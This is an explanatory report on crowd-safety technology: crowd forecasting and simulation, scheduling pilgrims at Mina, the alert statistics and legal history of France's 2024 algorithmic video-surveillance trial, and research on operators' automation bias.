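*Crowd Safety Manager* (Krishnakumari, Hoogendoorn-Lanser and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger system that the Scheveningen forecasts belong to. The system displays a three-dimensional map of the resort with live data, including visitor numbers from a panel of more than 2 million phone users in the Netherlands. The Municipality of The Hague's own *Crowd Safety Manager* also lists vehicle counts, public transport information and car park occupancy as inputs. The municipality and the police look at the same map, so they do not have to reconcile different pictures of the crowd.

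The system is meant to estimate risk as well as crowd size. Its designers used a bow-tie model, a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For the causes, the system combines expected crowding with aggravating factors such as the weather, the crowd's mood and the reason people have come. These factors matter because five thousand people spread along a beach are a smaller risk than five thousand waiting for a delayed concert, even though the crowds are the same size.

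Krishnakumari and colleagues worked mainly on the left side, especially on forecasts several days ahead. XGBoost was the most accurate method they compared. They judged the predictions adequate but thought some locations needed more input data, which is consistent with the later failure at the Beach Stadium.

Methods for turning a crowding forecast into a risk estimate are much less developed, and the 2026 evaluation still forecasts head counts. Hoogendoorn told MICD that he would consider the work successful only once it could convert a predicted crowd into a tangible risk. Duives (2025), in *Crowd management solutions*, gives a standard risk calculation that multiplies the probability of an incident by how often it occurs and how severe its effects are. However, serious crowd accidents are too rare at any one site to provide that probability.

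Accounts differ on how well the system has worked in practice. The municipality tested it in the summer of 2022, at events including the Invictus Games. *Crowd Safety Manager*, from Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations, says the system proved its worth that year and is also used in Rotterdam and Utrecht. The Municipality of The Hague's *Crowd Measurements*, however, says a 2022 pilot did not give enough insight into the real situation. The municipality says it began a one-year trial of a new AI system for counting visitors along the boulevard in 2025 because it and the police did not always have the right data to manage the crowd.

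Rotterdam's control room has used a crowd monitor with some of the same phone data since April 2023. In *Crowd monitoring*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city describes the monitor as an additional tool that helps staff decide, for example, where to send enforcement officers. Cities evidently find a shared map useful enough to keep, but none of these accounts compares decisions or incidents at events with and without the tool.

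### Simulation faster than real time

A pedestrian simulation starts from the people now present and moves each one forward, step by step, according to rules for how people walk. It does not need earlier counts from the same place, so in principle it can forecast a situation that has never occurred there. To be useful during an event, it has to finish well before the period it predicts.

*Essentials of an Integrated Crowd Management Support System* (Vizzari and Bandini, 2016) describes the main kinds of crowd model. Social-force models treat people as particles, with virtual forces that pull them towards their destination and push them away from walls and each other. Cellular automata divide the floor into small cells and move people from cell to cell. These models reproduce individual paths less precisely but run much faster, and their overall results are still realistic. Researchers can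 check both kinds against measurements of how speed varies with density. Models that add panic or other emotions are usually not validated.

The HERMES research project built an evacuation assistant for an arena in Düsseldorf. The assistant combined automatic detection and counting of people with a short-term simulation of how they would leave. Vizzari and Bandini class it as a prototype and point out that it essentially covered evacuations. Evacuations are much easier to simulate because the software can assume that everyone wants to get out as quickly as possible, generally by the shortest path. Visitors at a festival may be heading for another stage, a toilet or a friend, or may intend to stay where they are.

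A control room also needs more than the simulation. HERMES and an earlier system of the same type had one component that interpreted the sensor data and another that simulated the next few minutes. Their developers suggested a third component to connect the two and support decisions, but did not describe it in detail. Vizzari and Bandini outline what it would have to do, but leave its design to future work. It would start a ten-minute simulation at regular intervals, for example every minute, or whenever the flow through an entrance jumped. It would then find the congested areas in the result, relate them to the passages around them, and suggest a response.

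Later systems run some of the simulation in the days before the event. González-Villa, Cuesta and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-support system for safety and security assessment and management in smart cities*, built a tool for evacuating public places during terrorist attacks and deployed it in pilot studies. It calculates the shortest routes out, identifies points where too many people would meet, and tries alternatives until it finds the plan with the best balance of evacuation time and congestion. It can update this plan as the counts change. Fire and smoke take too long to simulate during an emergency, so the team simulated likely cases beforehand and stored the results.

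SAIL divided the work in a similar way in 2025. Security Delta's *Digital Twin Keeps SAIL Amsterdam on Course* (2025) describes a shared digital map of the festival, with 180 data sources and about 20 partner organisations. Organisers could simulate visitor flows in advance, while the Delft researchers worked on using AI to predict them live.

### Turning a forecast into advice

When a forecast shows that a square will be full at 21:40, staff still have to choose how to respond. Duives groups the possible measures under four principles: increase throughput, distribute the crowd, limit interactions and regulate inflow. For example, staff might open another exit, send people to a different stage, make a path one-way or close a gate. Software can help them choose by finding a prepared scenario that resembles the current situation, simulating the effect of each measure, or working out a schedule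 that keeps the crowd from forming.

#### Matching a prepared scenario

Duives describes two ways to draw up the what-if scenarios in an event plan. Planners can start from a disturbance, such as a cloudburst or a full train, and work out how the crowd would react and who could get hurt. Or they can start from an injury and work back to its possible causes.

During the event, someone has to recognise which scenario is unfolding. Godoy (2020), in *Forecasting Crowd Movements in Real-Time*, automated this step for SAIL. Godoy identified eight problems that could occur on the site, among them narrow paths, crossing flows and a popular viewpoint for the tall ships, and simulated each at six levels of crowding. That gave a library of 48 scenarios. The software compares the live data with every moment of every scenario and picks the closest match:

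mismatch = w₁ × difference₁ + w₂ × difference₂ + … + w₉₂ × difference₉₂

The 92 differences come from seven measures, including density, flow and travel time, in each of 13 areas, plus the number of people about to arrive by ferry. The weights w set how much each difference counts. The software uses the rest of the best-matching scenario as its forecast. All the heavy computing happens before the event, so organisers do not need a supercomputer on the day.

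Godoy then distorted the incoming data to test the method. At high densities, undercounts reduced the forecast's accuracy more than overcounts did, because they led the software to pick a scenario with a thinner crowd and forecast too little crowding. The error from an overcount was limited because the software could go no higher than the most crowded scenario in its library. Undercounts are also a practical concern, because cameras tend to miss people in dense crowds.

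The method can also pick a scenario that matches the crowd at the moment but then develops differently. Two scenarios may show the same density on a quay, one because a ferry has just unloaded and the other because people have stopped to look at a ship. The first crowd disperses within minutes while the second keeps growing, so picking the wrong scenario would also mean recommending the wrong response. Adding more scenarios does not necessarily help, since it also adds near-duplicates that the software can confuse.

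#### Simulating each measure

A more direct approach is to simulate the same crowd several times, with a different measure each time. *Computational decision support for crowd management applications* is a Delft case study of the Grote Markt, the main square of Breda. It compares how traffic regulators, directional guidance and objects placed in the square affect density and walking speed. Of the three measures, the traffic regulators were the most effective.

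The study identifies two obstacles to using such simulations during events: uncertainty about the models and the computing power they require. It addresses the uncertainty with exploratory modelling, running the model under many assumptions instead of one best guess. A crowd management measure that works in most of the runs is a safer choice than one that works very well in a single run. The proposed procedure is to explore the range of outcomes, select the interesting cases and evaluate the measures on them.

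Bruijl (2022) applied the same idea to the train and metro station beside Amsterdam's main football stadium and two concert halls, where large crowds arrive together after events. Bruijl first asked crowd management experts which measures were relevant and then simulated the effects of those measures. Both studies show that software can rank measures for a known place, but the rankings are based on simulated pedestrians, and neither study tested whether real crowds respond the same way.

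#### Scheduling the pilgrims at Mina

The most ambitious attempt to prevent crowding by calculation took place at Mina, where pilgrims on the Hajj throw pebbles at pillars on the Jamarat Bridge. After the crush of 2006, the Saudi ministry of municipal affairs introduced a Pilgrim Scheduler, which INFORMS's *Using Analytics to Safely Manage Large-Scale Crowds* describes. It gives pilgrims a time for the ritual and a one-way route from their camp, so that flows do not meet or cross. In simplified form, the calculation is:

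minimise the sum of |assigned time − preferred time| over all groups

so that the number of people on each road, in each tunnel and on each level of the bridge stays within its capacity at all times

Suppose three groups of 2,000 pilgrims all want to go at 10:00, and their street can safely carry 2,000 people per half hour. The best schedule sends one group at 9:30, one at 10:00 and one at 10:30, so the groups' departures differ from their preferred times by a total of 60 minutes. The real problem has more than 3 million variables and can't be solved exactly in a reasonable time. The software therefore works in stages, each time holding most of the choices fixed and optimising the rest, and finds a good schedule within minutes.

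In this example, if the 9:30 group leaves half an hour late, 4,000 people enter a street in a period meant for 2,000. The schedule is safe only if groups leave on time, so someone has to notice a late group and hold it back. The ministry also used video and radio-frequency tags to control the flows, and simulations to predict where high densities would occur.

INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, credits these methods with saving lives and notes that no crowd disaster had happened since 2007. But on 24 September 2015, more than 700 people died in a crush at Mina. The INFORMS account does not cover that year's pilgrimage, so it doesn't show whether the ministry still used the scheduler, whether the groups kept to their times and routes, or whether the plan was at fault. The earlier years without a disaster are also weak evidence for the scheduler, because the ministry launched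 projects worth $7 billion after the 2006 disaster and scheduling was one of many changes.

### Live recommendations and language models

Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra (2026), in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*, describe a system that covers nearly the whole chain, from cameras and drones to instructions on the guards' phones. They report using it at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage in India that draws millions, and at a cricket team's victory parade. Gradient boosting forecasts congestion five minutes ahead, and every minute the software gives each zone a score:

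score = 0.4 × density + 0.35 × forecast + 0.25 × anomaly

The anomaly term is 1 if the density is unusual for that zone and 0 otherwise. If density and forecast are in the same units, a zone with 3 people per square metre, a forecast of 6 and an anomaly scores 3.55. A zone with 5 people per square metre, a forecast of 4 and no anomaly scores 3.4, so the emptier zone gets priority because it is filling up. The software then goes through the guards one by one and sends each to the zone with the greatest unmet need, within limits on distance and minimum staffing. It doesn't recommend what guards should do when they get there.

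At the Kumbh Mela, the system reportedly redirected 14 guards within 2.1 minutes of an alert, compared with an average of 7.8 minutes under manual coordination in earlier years, when the crowds and presumably the staff were different. The five-minute forecasts had a reported average error of 8.3%. But the average error in measured density was 3.2 people per square metre, so a true density of 5 could easily appear as 2 or 8. A forecast may therefore agree closely with the camera's next reading while both are wrong.

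Drishti's redeployment advice comes from the scoring formula above, which a supervisor can check by hand, and not from its large language model. The model runs a chatbot through which visitors report a missing person or a medical problem in any of twelve languages. The team reports that the chatbot completed 89% of these conversations without a human operator, which measures how well it fills in forms.

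Some training for crowd managers now also covers language models. MICD's *AiMTT publishes learning module on crowd management* announces a free course that uses SAIL as its example and covers real-time alerts and language models for crowd simulation. The course is teaching material, so it doesn't test a model's advice in a control room. A proper test would give a language model data from recorded events, withholding the outcomes, and have experienced crowd managers judge its instructions alongside those of human colleagues. Fluent wording would make the instructions harder to judge, because one that sounds competent could still send people towards a locked exit.

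### Why good advice is harder than good measurement

Closing a gate can move the crowding to the area outside it. In the worked example, 3 people arrive every second, so a closed gate leaves 180 more people outside every minute. If they wait in an empty forecourt of 360 square metres, the density there also reaches 5 people per square metre after 10 minutes. Advice to close the gate therefore needs to include somewhere for new arrivals to go or a way to stop them from coming.

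Suppose a gate closes while 3 people per second are arriving at it, and staff direct them to a second entrance, which can let in 2 people per second and already receives 1. If everyone follows the instruction, 4 people per second arrive at the second entrance and its queue grows by 2 per second. If half follow it, that queue grows by only 0.5 per second, but 1.5 people per second still collect at the closed gate. The best instruction therefore depends on how many people will follow it, which nobody knows beforehand. People also respond to the crowd without any instruction. Godoy expected visitors at SAIL to choose poor routes because they were trying to avoid the crowd.

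Reactions to a forecast also make its accuracy hard to judge and can bias later forecasts. MICD's *Research to prevent crowds* mentions warnings such as "don't come to Scheveningen" among the measures that a forecast could prompt. If the forecast is 20,000 visitors and only 12,000 come after the city issues a warning, the forecast appears to be wrong by 8,000. It may have been wrong, or the warning may have kept people away. A model later trained on that day's data will associate similar weather with 12,000 visitors, and may forecast too few on a similar day without a warning. To avoid this, staff have to record what they did and when, and developers have to include those records in the training data.

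The greatest difficulty in evaluating advice is that nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision. By contrast, an engineer can check a density reading against a manual count of the same picture. Roy Choudhury and colleagues state that Drishti detected a dangerous density 11 minutes before the situation would have become unmanageable, and issued instructions at the parade 4.2 minutes before manual coordination would have responded. Each figure depends on an event that did not take place. Most dense crowds disperse without an accident, so an alert would usually be followed by a calm ending even if the advice were useless.

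A simulation can run an event with and without a measure, but its results depend on the same assumptions about walking and obedience that are in doubt. Field trials are possible for mild measures. A resort such as Scheveningen has many similar summer days, and the municipality could use a recommended diversion on a randomly chosen half of them and compare the densities. It could not do the same with a gate in front of a crowd already close to the limit, because withholding the measure might kill someone. For those decisions, evidence has to come from simulations, exercises and the close study of past incidents. Duives's chapter, a practical guide to such measures, lists their impact among the subjects for the future of crowd management.

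## Setting alert thresholds: results of the French trial of 2024

A crowd-monitoring tool alerts the operator only when a density reading or forecast passes a threshold. A low threshold makes operators spend much of the event checking crowds that are in no danger, but with a high one, a crowd can become dangerous before the tool raises an alert. France tested such tools at festivals, concerts and the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. An official committee then published how many alerts the tools raised and how few of these gave staff a reason to act.

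### The trade-off

Suppose a control room wants an alert whenever density exceeds 5 people per square metre, the upper limit for a standing crowd. Its cameras have a typical error of 0.5 people per square metre in either direction, slightly better than the 12% deviation that Johansson and colleagues found at Mina. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every dense crowd is either at 4.5 people per square metre, which is safe, or at 5.5, which is dangerous, and that there are 200 safe crowds for every dangerous one. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the choice of threshold has these effects:

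| Threshold (people per m²) | Dangerous crowds missed | False alerts per 200 safe crowds | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2% | 100 | 1 in 103 |
| 5 | 16% | 32 | 1 in 39 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 5 | 1 in 10 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 5.5 removes six in seven false alerts, but the tool then misses half of the dangerous crowds. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas more accurate measurement reduces both. If the typical measurement error were 0.25 instead of 0.5, a tool with a threshold of 5 would miss 2% of dangerous crowds and raise 5 false alerts per 200 safe ones.

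A high threshold also leaves staff less time to respond, because an alert at 5 people per square metre comes only when the area is already at its limit.

How low the alert threshold can be set depends partly on how many people the control room has to check alerts. A missed event can lead to deaths, while a false alert takes up perhaps a minute of an operator's time, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But an operator who needs a minute for each alert can check at most 60 an hour. If more arrive, some will go unchecked, and one of those may be for a real event.

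### Why most alerts need no action

Dangerous crowding is so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts. Suppose software checks 100 camera views once a minute for ten hours, which makes 60,000 checks, and a dangerous crowd is visible in 6 of them. The software recognises 99% of dangerous crowds and wrongly raises an alert for only 1% of the other views. It will then raise about 6 correct alerts and 600 false ones, or roughly one a minute all day. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

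share of alerts that are correct = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of checks in which the crowd is dangerous, d is the share of those that the software detects, and f is the share of the other checks that trigger an alert. If r is 1 in 10,000, f would also have to be about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alerts to be correct.

Most dense crowds disperse safely, so most reports from even a perfect density sensor would require no action from the control room. An evaluation therefore has to count how many alerts were useful as well as how many were correct.

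### How the French trial worked

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympics allowed software to analyse images from security cameras and drones in real time, as an experiment due to end on 31 March 2025. Its only permitted purpose was to secure sporting, recreational and cultural events that were at particular risk because of their size or circumstances. The law ruled out facial recognition, and the software could look for eight types of situation:

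- a person or vehicle in a forbidden zone (an intrusion)
- movement in a forbidden direction
- excessive density
- a sudden crowd movement
- an abandoned object
- a firearm
- a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall

Four organisations used the software: the Paris police, RATP (which runs the Paris metro), the national railway SNCF and the town of Cannes. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 of them in stations, but only a few dozen people to watch the video, which explains the interest in the software.

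Parliament also required an evaluation by a committee that included some of its own members. The committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, January 2025), mainly concerns software from the company Wintics. Cannes used a product from another company, Videtics.

Each alert told the operator which type of situation the software had detected, but did not mark on the picture what had triggered it. RATP would have liked such a mark, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without being influenced by the software. The operator then decided whether the alert called for a response. The software did not learn during the trial, so any improvement came from better settings and more practised staff.

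### The alert counts

Each row of the table covers one user and one period. The users kept their own statistics and defined "useful" in their own ways, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| User and period | Situation | Alerts | False alerts | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Density | 401 | 42 (10%) | No separate figure |
| Paris police, Paralympics | All four types counted | 431 | 45 (10%) | 55 |
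| RATP, Olympics | Density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Density | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| Cannes film festival | All types | 37,194 | No figure | 0 of the 25,639 handled |

About nine in ten density alerts from the Paris police and RATP were correct, a much higher share than in the calculation with 60,000 checks. This is because the users counted an alert as correct if the crowd was as dense as the setting required, whether or not anyone was in danger. Crowds often reached that density but were rarely in danger, so few correct alerts involved danger, and RATP found one in 305 of them useful.

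Intrusion alerts were false more often than density alerts, yet the committee considered them among the most useful. A person on a railway track without permission is always a problem, while the danger of a dense crowd depends on whether it is moving, how it formed and whether it can get out. But RATP found only 11 of 1,546 intrusion alerts useful, partly because the software often detected maintenance workers who were allowed to be there.

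The committee states that RATP's software raised 1,569 alerts during the whole Olympics and that staff passed 14 of them on to the security control centre. That total includes only correct alerts (1,222 for intrusions, 305 for density and 42 for objects). Including the 516 false alerts, operators had 2,085 to look at, or about 149 for each one they passed on. For the Paralympics, the committee gives 472 alerts, of which staff passed on 7.

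The Paris police had the highest share of useful alerts. At the Paralympics, 55 of 431 alerts led the command room to take some action. The 431 include alerts for density, wrong-way movement, fire and crowd movement, but not for intrusions, which the police were also monitoring. If none of the 55 was false, at least 28 of them concerned density, because the other three types produced only 27 correct alerts in total.

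This is hard to reconcile with another of the committee's findings, that abnormal density never required an intervention. Most likely, the police counted smaller steps as actions, while the committee counted only cases in which someone had to go to the spot. The committee credits the Paris police with a single intervention that depended on the software, after an intrusion at the rowing and canoeing venue of Vaires-sur-Marne. The smaller steps could still matter for crowd safety, since a control room might slow the flow at an entrance without sending anyone else. The published figures do not break down the 55 actions.

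At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alerts, more than the staff could check. If it ran throughout the festival's twelve days, that was an alert about every 28 seconds. Nine municipal police officers took turns, one at a time, to cover the whole day. They handled 25,639 of the alerts (69%), none of which required an officer at the scene. Whether any of the 11,555 unhandled alerts did is unknown.

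Many of these alerts came from situations that were hard to recognise or did not matter. The firearm detector responded to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses. The intrusion alerts were mostly accurate, but the festival's own security guards had triggered them. Cannes reduced unwanted alerts at later events by raising the thresholds, among other changes.

### Thresholds set to spare the operators

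During the same festival, Cannes had no density alerts. According to the Comité d'évaluation, users often chose a high density threshold, such as a group of more than 10 people at more than 5 per square metre, to avoid disturbing their operators. With such a setting, a density tool can confirm a dangerous situation but gives little or no advance warning.

High thresholds also make a tool appear more accurate, because only the most obvious cases trigger an alert. SNCF reported that 100% of its density alerts during the Olympics were correct, but there were only five. A tool whose alerts are wrong three times in ten would still get five right in a row about one time in six.

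The settings for crowd movements were even stricter. RATP set its software to detect very fast movements, and received one alert at a Taylor Swift concert before the Olympics and none during the Games. The absence of alerts may mean that no crowd ran, that some ran too slowly to trigger an alert, or that the software missed fast movements.

The totals also depend on the minimum interval between alerts, which RATP set at 30 seconds for alerts of the same type from the same zone of the same camera. A crowd that stayed above the threshold for ten minutes could therefore produce about 20 alerts, so RATP's 346 density alerts may have come from far fewer crowds. A longer interval would have given operators fewer repeat alerts, but the software might then have failed to report a second problem in the same zone. To reduce repetition, the committee suggested letting operators pause the analysis of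 a camera themselves, for example while maintenance staff were working in view. The software on trial did not allow this.

The committee's general statement that the software reported only a few rare cases of excessive density matches the results from SNCF and Cannes, but not those from the Paris police and RATP, which together recorded 747 such alerts. Either their thresholds were lower or they watched much denser places, and their false-alert rates of 10% and 12% do not show how the tool would perform with a different threshold.

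### Missed events and the Gare de Lyon

To find missed events, someone has to watch the footage and note what the software should have reported. The share of real events it detected is then:

detection rate = correct alerts / (correct alerts + missed events)

The software's detection rate cannot be calculated from the published counts, because they do not show how often it failed to detect dense crowds. RATP had 305 correct density alerts. If the software missed no cases, its detection rate was 100%, but if it missed 305, the rate was 50%. The false-alert rate would be 12% either way.

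The committee repeatedly asked for checks on samples of footage, but only some users made any, and only occasionally. The Paris police made none on their own initiative, citing a lack of time and resources. When committee members visited Vaires-sur-Marne during the Paralympics, they learned that the software had detected two police patrols in a monitored zone. Nobody had checked whether it had missed any others until the committee asked the police to do so, and the police found that there had been only those two. This check, which covered a single day, produced one of the few confirmed results on missed events.

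SNCF compared its alerts with the incident reports staff sent to its command post. It found no reported incident that the software should have detected on the cameras in the trial. This is weaker evidence than a review of the footage, because staff report only what they notice and consider worth reporting. A dense crowd that dispersed after a few minutes might appear in neither the alerts nor the reports.

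The comparison included the disruption at the Gare de Lyon, a large Paris station, on 30 July 2024. SNCF reviewed its camera footage and concluded that none of the cameras set up to detect density could have captured excessive crowding that day. The software therefore did not technically miss anything, but the control room still got no warning from the density tool. A detection rate calculated only from what the cameras can capture leaves out this kind of failure. It can also give operators a false sense of coverage if they take the absence of alerts to mean that the whole station is clear.

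The committee would also have liked staff to stage incidents, such as an abandoned bag or an intrusion, to see whether the software reacted. Testing most of the eight situations this way would take little effort. But nobody can safely stage a dangerously dense crowd, and a random sample of footage would contain very few such crowds. Reviewing the busiest hours at the busiest cameras would find more of them for the same effort, though the result would apply only to those conditions.

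### Uneven performance

The committee lists crowd movements among the situations that the software detected satisfactorily overall, together with intrusion, wrong-way movement and density, but under the next heading it calls the results for crowd movements uncertain and in need of improvement. The counts support the second assessment. The Paris police recorded two detections at the Paralympics, both correct, SNCF reported two in all, and Cannes had none during its festival. SNCF also found that the software could mistake a group of people walking unhurriedly in the same direction for a crowd movement. Four detections are too few to estimate how often this happens.

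The main difficulty with density was the position of the cameras. The Paris police had mounted some of theirs so high that the software had trouble separating people standing close together. Cameras too near the crowd also performed worse, because they did not show whole bodies.

Conditions also changed between setup and use. Technicians adjusted the software in fine weather, but heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced users to switch some cameras off for a time. Detection was worse at night, and generally better in corridors than in the open. If someone knocked a camera out of position, the software analysed the wrong part of the scene, so it gave false alerts and missed events. Temporary cameras sometimes sent pictures over a 4G connection too slow for the analysis to work properly.

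Detection of people lying on the ground was one of the least successful functions, although in principle it could have helped most in a crush, since falls can start a progressive collapse. The Paris police found during preparations that the software confused people with any object of similar size, and did not use the function during events. In Cannes, the software once mistook a pavement for a person. Even a working version would need a clear camera view of the ground, which a packed crowd blocks.

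Fire detection did not work well either. It responded to flashing lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise. The best of the eight functions had a simple geometrical definition, such as a line that nobody may cross. Excessive density also has such a definition, the number of people in an area, but an operator cannot decide whether to act from that number alone.

### Heavy staffing

The committee found that very few interventions depended on the software. Besides the one at Vaires-sur-Marne, SNCF had three during the Olympics (all for intrusions), one during the Paralympics (for an abandoned object) and three in earlier tests. RATP had a few, also for intrusions and objects. In Cannes, only one alert led officers to check something in person. It was for a weapon at the Christmas market, which turned out to be a blunt sword won at a fairground stall. None of these cases involved crowding.

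The committee's main explanation is that an exceptional number of police, stewards and volunteers were already there. At one Olympic stadium, a camera covered a side entrance that was closed to the public and guarded by police. The committee also thinks staff would have noticed a truly abnormal density without an alert, because crowds gather at exits and ticket machines, where staff usually are.

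That is plausible for intrusions, but less certain for density, because people close to a crush may not recognise it, as at the Love Parade. The trial could not settle this, because no user compared places that had many staff with similar places that had few. It also recorded no dangerous crowding that could have shown whether the staff or the software noticed first.

Software of this kind is most useful where there are too few staff to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly. SNCF did not use it in the stations near the Stade de France, where it had plenty of security agents, or in stations where nobody could have responded in time. If the nearest agent needs several minutes to reach a person crossing the tracks, even a correct alert comes too late. At Vaires-sur-Marne, which met both conditions, the monitored zone was a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols, but officers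 on bicycles could get there quickly, and a drone could check an alert before they arrived.

Someone also had to watch for alerts on a separate workstation, and the Paris police pointed out that it was difficult to spare an officer for this during a major event. Sparing someone would be even harder for a small festival.

The committee describes the operational value as limited but real, and warns against judging it only by the number of interventions. An alert may still help when the operator checks the camera and finds nothing wrong, because it directs attention to a place that carries some risk. RATP also reported that its response time after an alert had halved. In RATP and SNCF stations, density alerts sometimes revealed a broken ticket machine or an obstacle that was holding people up. The committee treats these as operating problems, outside the safety purpose the law allowed. They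 still matter for crowd management, however, because they cause crowding and staff can fix them before anyone is in danger.

Most users broadly favoured keeping the software, although the many irrelevant alerts early on had discouraged some staff in Paris and Cannes.

### The trial's legal status

The committee left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent. The French Senate's law committee wanted to extend it, and subtitled its review, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, "jouons les prolongations" ("let's play extra time").

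The extension took several attempts, so documents from 2025 and 2026 give different end dates. Parliament first added an extension to a law on transport security. In April 2025, the Constitutional Council ruled that the amendment had no connection with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a submission to the Council. The government then included an extension to 31 December 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025) tried unsuccessfully in *Amendement N° CL45* to bring that date forward by a year.

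A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026) gave the trial's end date as March 2027. This conflicts with a later amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, which extended the trial to 31 December 2030 by changing only the year, from 2027 to 2030, so the previous end date must have been 31 December 2027.

The later amendment was part of RIPOST, a broad public-order bill. Parliament gave the bill final approval on the night of 21 July 2026 (LCP, *Protoxyde d'azote, rodéos urbains, free parties*, 2026). The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026), and the law had appeared in France's official journal by 1 September (Banque des Territoires, *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée*, 2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), published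 after the Council's decision, confirms that article 50 of the enacted law extends the trial to 2030, presumably to 31 December, the date in the amendment.

The new law also extends the trial beyond particular events. Authorities may now use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. An authorisation can last up to three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, expects this to make the surveillance almost permanent in practice.

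Outside the trial, the rules have been stricter. In *Nice*, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the city could not use algorithms to analyse images from cameras at school entrances. Existing law allowed cameras in public spaces but did not authorise software to analyse their images systematically and automatically.

The evaluation committee considered it essential for users to learn what density is normal at each camera and adjust their thresholds, but short events made this difficult. Longer authorisations would give users time to do this and give evaluators enough footage to look for missed events. In September 2026, however, La Quadrature du Net still did not know whether the government would reappoint the committee.

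## Why operators rely too much on automated advice

Automation bias is following an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. An operator would have shown this bias during the Gare de Lyon disruption if they had assumed the station was clear because the density tool gave no alert.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, an operator acts on a wrong alert or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, if an operator closes a gate because of a false density alert, people who could safely have come in will build up outside. In an omission error, an operator misses a real problem because the tool has not raised an alert.

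Complacency is a narrower term for checking a system too rarely because it seems to be working. It leads mainly to omission errors, because a complacent operator does not look at cameras that have raised no alert. An operator who follows a wrong instruction, by contrast, may have evidence against it in plain view.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

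Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who work with the system. For example, a manager might connect a hundred cameras to alert software and assign one officer to it without asking how many alerts one person can check. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. The officer may start dismissing alerts because most have been pointless (the cry-wolf effect), yet still assume that an area without alerts is safe.

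### An experiment with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment best known from a 1999 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

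Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average results per student.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
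| Events overlooked, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65% of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

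The aid still improved the overall score by about five correct responses in 100. That score counts every event equally, which would be misleading for crowd safety. A tool could help an operator deal with dozens of minor queues while making the operator more likely to overlook the one crowd in danger.

### Why people stop checking

Operators cannot watch every camera at once. *See No Evil*, a review of the mental demands on video surveillance operators, lists overload, lapses of attention and distraction among their difficulties. It suggests a model in which whether people notice something depends on how conspicuous it is, how much effort it takes to look, whether they expect to see anything, and how much the information matters to them. An alert is conspicuous and takes almost no effort to find. A crowd building up on a camera without an alert may matter more, but the operator has to search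 for it and does not expect to find it.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when people have to monitor automation while other tasks compete for their attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not remove it. They also argued that automation bias depends partly on the same problems of attention and affects teams as well as individuals.

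Staff who monitor crowds often have other duties, such as checking tickets, and HSE's *Monitor the crowd*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises organisers to give them enough time for monitoring. But relieving staff of other duties may not be enough to stop them relying too much on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of this automation bias in pathology, cites earlier research that found the bias even when people had only one task, perhaps because the automated output was hard to verify. It also reports conflicting evidence on time pressure, with people short of time relying on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

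The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In a control room, accepting a density reading takes no effort, while questioning it may mean finding another camera and calling a steward by radio.

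People who have used a tool that is usually right have little reason to keep checking it. In the earlier example, a dangerous crowd was visible in 6 of 60,000 camera checks. An operator who looked at one random camera view a minute for ten hours would see a dangerous crowd at about one event in 17. At nearly all the others, checking would seem like a waste of time.

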